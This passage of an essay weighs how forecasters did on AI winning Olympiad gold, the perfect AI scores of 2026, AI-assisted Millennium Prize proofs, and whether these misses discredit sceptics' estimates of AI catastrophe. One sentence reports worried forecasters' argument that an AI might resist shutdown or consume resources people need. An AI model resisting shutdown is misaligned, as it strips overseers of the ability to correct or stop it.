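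Christiano's hardest-problem prediction held. Problem 6 of 2025 was combinatorics, so his rule selected it, and neither model solved it. The prediction had come closer to failing in 2024, when AlphaProof solved problem 6, which DeepMind described as the hardest in the competition. But that problem was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so the rule selected problem 3, which AlphaProof did not solve. The time limit would have ruled out AlphaProof's solution to problem 6 anyway. Epoch AI describes that solution as a long, tedious analysis of cases, the kind that Christiano had wanted his rule to guard against.

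Two other questions depended on conditions that had little to do with mathematical ability. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) requires the winning AI to be open source, and OpenAI and Google kept their models closed. The question was still unresolved in November 2025, when its 297 forecasters predicted a date of 28 August 2026.

The Polymarket question asked whether an AI would win gold by the end of 2025, but the answer depended on two named competitions, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad prize. Neither company's July result was a win in either competition. Struct, a site that records Polymarket trades, shows about $1 million in volume and a last price of 0.1 cents for a "Yes" share that would pay a dollar, which means traders had come to treat "No" as practically certain.

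| Forecast | Probability or date | Outcome | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters: gold by 2025 | 2.3% | Happened | 5.44 bits |
| XPT domain experts: gold by 2025 | 8.6% | Happened | 3.54 bits |
| Christiano: gold by 2025 | 8% | Happened | 3.64 bits |
| Yudkowsky: gold by 2025 | 16% | Happened | 2.64 bits |
| Christiano: hardest problem by 2025 | 4% | Did not happen | 0.06 bits |
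| Metaculus: gold for an open-source AI | 28 August 2026, as of November 2025 | Not met in July 2025; still open that November | None yet |
| Polymarket: gold through a named competition by end of 2025 | 0.1% at the last trades | Traded as a near-certain "No" | Not comparable |

Someone who saw only the Polymarket price might conclude that AI failed to reach gold in 2025. The XPT's percentages and the bet are easier to compare with each other because the people who settled them accepted the same two results.

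### The perfect scores of July 2026

After the 2025 contest, a student with three IMO golds told a reporter that the odds of a perfect AI score the following year were "50-50". Two Chinese companies announced perfect scores in July 2026. Xiaohongshu, the social media company known in English as RedNote, used a language model called dots-note-3.0. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, describes it as the lightest of a family of three. Huawei used Celia, its AI assistant. Dolinar confirmed Huawei's 42 points in a statement printed in *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026), a Chinese news report.

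The companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules forbade any human help and that the IMO's organisers marked the solutions. Seven of the 666 students had perfect scores, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that each scored 42 points, but this was an informal test that the IMO did not mark.

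Open models were close behind. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* reports 30 points for a DeepSeek model whose weights anyone can download, one point above the 2026 gold boundary of 29. Cline, an AI coding tool company, took the best of several attempts at each problem, which no student can do. Xiaohongshu promised to open-source its own model after the contest, whereas the IMO Grand Challenge called for release beforehand. People could therefore dispute whether either result counts as an open-source AI winning gold under the rules.

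A perfect score does not depend on where the jury sets the gold boundary or on which problem is very hard. The 2026 paper also seems to have been harder for people than the 2025 one, judging by the gold boundary, which fell from 35 to 29. The perfect scores cannot show that the models of July 2025 would have won gold on an ordinary paper, but they limit how much of the 2025 result luck can explain. If the 2025 problems had suited AI less well, it would probably have reached gold a year later. Christiano would then have gained an eighth of a bit instead of losing one bit, and the XPT's low probabilities for 2025 would have looked sensible. The reported median dates, 2030 for the experts and 2035 for the superforecasters, would still have been four and nine years too late.

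## Whether the miss discredits sceptical forecasters

The superforecasters who gave Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance also thought AI very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Critics argue that because these forecasters were so wrong about how fast AI would improve, their views on how dangerous it will be deserve less trust. The miss is a fairly strong reason to doubt their forecasts of AI progress, but a weaker reason to doubt their forecasts of catastrophe, since the two sides disagree about much besides speed.

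### The argument and its target

In September 2025, Dylan Matthews discussed the tournament in the Vox article *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress*, whose headline continues "They were all wrong." Matthews begins by noting that the AI researcher François Chollet had recently come to expect general AI sooner, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had grown more pessimistic about one of the abilities it would need. A reader who knows less than either of them would struggle to check their reasoning, but could look at who has predicted well before.

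Some AI safety researchers go further and argue that superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk should have almost no influence on anyone's views. They say that deference has to rest on a good record in the same field, that predicting elections is a different skill from predicting AI, and that superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. A few add that the superforecasters they have talked to didn't know the main arguments that AI is dangerous, though this evidence is anecdotal.

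Hadshar gives the disputed estimates. A catastrophe here means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Median XPT forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, domain experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
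| AI extinction, domain experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. But the superforecasters were sceptics only by comparison. They thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by then, and when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, they gave AI the largest share.

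### How far one event should move anyone

The choice of score affects how bad the Olympiad miss looks. The Brier score is 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the domain experts, so both did very badly and the difference is small. The log scores of 5.4 and 3.5 bits separate them more clearly. The gap of 1.9 bits means the experts gave the actual outcome 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

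As in the bet, a reader can use such ratios to update their trust by Bayes' rule. Yudkowsky's 16% is about seven times the superforecasters' 2.3%, so a reader who had trusted both equally should now split that trust about 87 to 13 in his favour. A reader who had favoured the superforecasters nine to one should now favour them 56 to 44. If the 2.3% partly reflects the curve that an analyst drew through forecast dates, and the underlying belief was nearer 4%, the ratio drops to four and the second reader should favour the superforecasters 69 to 31.

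Even these shifts are too large for deciding whom to trust about AI in general. The calculation treats each forecaster as a single hypothesis that the event either supports or undermines, but a good forecaster can give one bad answer, particularly on a minor question in a tournament with 172 questions.

A single event also cannot refute a probability. Events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 tries. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 2.3% to each of 38 unrelated events. There is a 59% chance that at least one of them will happen, and a critic looking for the worst miss will find it. The critics need to show that superforecasters habitually underestimated AI progress, which requires results from more questions.

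### The 38 questions that have resolved

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on all 38. Four of the questions were about AI's performance on tests: the Olympiad, the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. For these, the paper lists the probability each group gave to the result AI achieved.

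| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The superforecasters' forecasts were too low on all four tests, and lower than the experts' each time. The four results aren't independent, because language models improved faster than people expected, and someone who misjudged that one trend in 2022 would have missed all four. If the results were independent, a reader could multiply the ratios and shift trust towards the experts by a factor of 65. If they amount to a single result, a fair factor is the geometric mean of the ratios, about 2.8. The right factor is somewhere in between, probably nearer 2.8, since all four tests reward much the same skill with text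 and reasoning.

The experts were also wrong, which weakens the case for relying on them instead of the sceptical forecasters. They gave AI less than a one-in-eleven chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, though that estimate may come from only a few responses.

Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Climate technology helps explain how the superforecasters kept up. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Both groups were too optimistic, but the superforecasters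 less so. Expecting technology to change slowly made them less accurate on AI but more accurate here. A critic of that approach therefore has to argue that AI is an exception to a rule that usually works.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either a formula that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change formula but not the trend formula. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Both formulas do well on such questions. The overall parity between the groups is therefore limited evidence about forecasting AI, where the surprises came from rapid change.

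The institute also tested the critics' inference directly by comparing each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks. All the correlations were close to zero, which suggests that people who forecast well to 2025 were about as worried about extinction as those who forecast badly.

The zero correlation between accuracy and estimates of AI risk is a weaker reply to the critics than it would be if most of the 38 questions had been about AI. The questions also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture, so a participant who was right about MATH and wrong about hydrogen would come out as average. The institute's article gives each group's average probability for the four AI tests, but reports the correlation with risk only for accuracy across all subjects. The result is good evidence that general forecasting skill doesn't lead people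 to one view of AI risk, but skill at forecasting AI could still be linked to risk estimates.

Comparing the groups gives a hint of such a link, since the domain experts were both closer on AI and more worried. Yudkowsky, who was closer still on the Olympiad, was more worried than either group. But people who worry about AI usually expect it to advance quickly, so they would tend to do better in this comparison whether or not their views on catastrophe were correct. The Olympiad result supports their expectation of rapid progress, but it supports their other beliefs only to the extent that those follow from rapid progress.

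### From fast progress to catastrophe

A survey after the tournament shows how much participants' estimates of extinction risk depended on how fast they expected AI to advance. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who answered it had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. When asked to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070, they raised it to 1%. The domain experts went from 2% to 6%. With both groups making the same assumption about timing, the experts' estimate was still six times as high as the superforecasters', compared with about nine times before.

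On the same assumption, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2200 at 3%, and the experts put it at 7%. Part of the remaining disagreement was therefore about how long disaster would take to follow AGI. The critics have a point here, because if superforecasters expect everything about AI to happen too late, some of the risk they assigned to the 22nd century belongs in this one. Their own numbers would then imply a 1% to 3% chance of extinction by 2100, which is several times their original figure but still far from Yudkowsky's level of alarm. This calculation is rough because the survey, unlike the tournament, did not define extinction, and only about two dozen experts answered.

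The written arguments help explain why the estimates did not converge. Sceptical participants doubted that an AI could reach people in remote places, or would devote the resources to doing so. They expected humans to defend themselves, regulators to keep AI out of critical systems, and AI to help with safety. Worried participants replied that an AI might resist being shut down or use up resources that people need, and that it might have to succeed only once. A model that can prove theorems may be more able to do harm, but its Olympiad score can't show whether it would try to or whether people would stop it.

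Discrediting the superforecasters also gives a reader no reason to go above the experts' estimate of extinction risk. Suppose a reader gives equal weight to the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 and the experts' 3%, for an estimate of 1.7%. If the reader counts the Olympiad result in full against the superforecasters' judgement of extinction, which is generous to the critics, the estimate rises to 2.4%. Even with the factor of 65, it would reach only 3%. A reader who had trusted the superforecasters nine to one would move proportionally more, from 0.6% to 1.1% with the Olympiad result alone and to 2.7% with the factor of 65.

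Before any of the AI questions resolved, there seemed to be some evidence in the sceptics' favour, because participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure, and 0.24% among the top fifth of experts. Hadshar mentions some evidence that people with this skill also make more accurate short-run forecasts. But superforecasters outscored the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small social group who often discuss forecasts with one another, and the top fifth of experts was only five people. The four AI results are better evidence because they show how forecasts compared with what happened.

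*The AI Risk Spectrum* treats the miss as a reason to prepare earlier, whichever forecasters are right about extinction. If forecasters of every kind underestimate near-term progress, dangerous abilities may arrive before the safety measures meant for them.

The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. The concerned participants, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. They worked together to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most. This is a much better way to choose a test than picking a memorable miss afterwards. The XPT's short-run questions were not designed for this purpose, and according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, participants agreed far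 more about near-term AI than about its risks, which limits how well those questions can distinguish between the two sides.

### What forecasters have done since

An earlier forecasting contest on Metaculus showed no clear sign that the crowd underestimated AI. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, checked where the true answer to each question fell within the range the crowd had predicted. If the crowd were unbiased, the answers should fall evenly across its ranges, and a statistical test found no clear departure from that. Such a test can miss a moderate bias when there are few questions, but the result still counts against the idea that crowds always underestimate AI.

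Forecasts for 2025 were fairly accurate on benchmarks. Epoch AI reviewed a survey of 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, who had forecast one year ahead. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. The respondents were also close on machine-learning research problems, somewhat too high on one software benchmark, and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity one. Forecasting one year ahead is much easier than forecasting three, and the respondents had recent results to extend.

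Half of the people who forecast AI progress in 2025 expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would be extremely bad. Those who expected such machines by 2030 made very slightly worse forecasts for 2025 than those who expected them later, though the difference could be chance. So even among people who followed AI closely, a year of results was little evidence of whose long-run view was right.

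Superforecasters now expect more of AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. Superforecasters answer the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May 2026. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

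In the same survey, superforecasters and experts rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Over nine months the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which closed about half the gap between them. The superforecasters also expected that by 2028 AI would manage, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person eight hours, while the experts expected this by 2030.

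These experts are not the ones in the XPT, and many are economists and policy researchers, so the comparison across years is loose. In an earlier round, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the experts still usually predicted more progress when the two groups differed. But readers who discount superforecasters today because of what they said in 2022 are discounting a view that many have partly given up. Even after this shift, 70% of superforecasters expect AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts.

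### The Millennium Prize Problems

LEAP's forecasts about mathematics have already begun to look too low. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Until 2026 mathematicians had solved only one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked experts how likely AI was to solve another or substantially help solve it. They answered in August and September 2025, within two months of the Olympiad results. Their median forecasts were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

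Panellists who gave high probabilities often cited the Olympiad golds as a sign of rapid growth, while those who gave low ones thought the contest was a different kind of challenge. One mathematician described it as gifted students "spending an afternoon on a problem solvable with known techniques", whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career. This distinction was reasonable but turned out to be a poor guide to timing.

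OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, proved that the equations describing how fluids move can break down in finite time. The company had an internal model attempt all six open Millennium Prize problems. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

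The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur, was proved on 20 November. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with the company's model Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean that independent mathematicians then checked with several programs. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Their log loss was 3.3 bits, less than for their Olympiad miss, but this time the horizon was short and they had far more evidence of what AI could do. Superforecasters were not alone in being surprised, since Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

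The sceptics may still get some credit on LEAP's original question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that the Clay institute must recognise the solution, which it does no sooner than two years after publication. Neither proof can meet that condition by the end of 2027. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster interviewed, had noticed the rule and gave 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The panel's medians for 2030 were 20.4% for experts and 20.5% for superforecasters. If the Clay institute accepts either proof in time, both groups will receive almost exactly the same penalty, so the result will give no reason to trust one over the other.

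### Mathematical ability and real-world effects

Yudkowsky took the Riemann proof as a warning, calling the problem "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI." Williams takes that possibility seriously but also suggests that the ability to prove hard theorems may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so a model that has it might still struggle to plan a wedding. Defenders of the superforecasters can make the same argument about the Olympiad, which measures a narrow skill under controlled conditions.

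Some evidence suggests that effects outside the tests have also exceeded expectations. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, even though these respondents expected faster progress than almost anyone else. But they overestimated public alarm, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

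The forecasts most closely related to catastrophe were about weapons. Respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, which it did. Many had doubted that a model could give useful help to people without expert training. Epoch AI notes that superforecasters and biology experts in a separate study similarly drastically underestimated how much AI would help with biological tasks. These errors matter more than the Olympiad miss for deciding how far to trust sceptics about AI risk, because they concern one way AI could kill many people.
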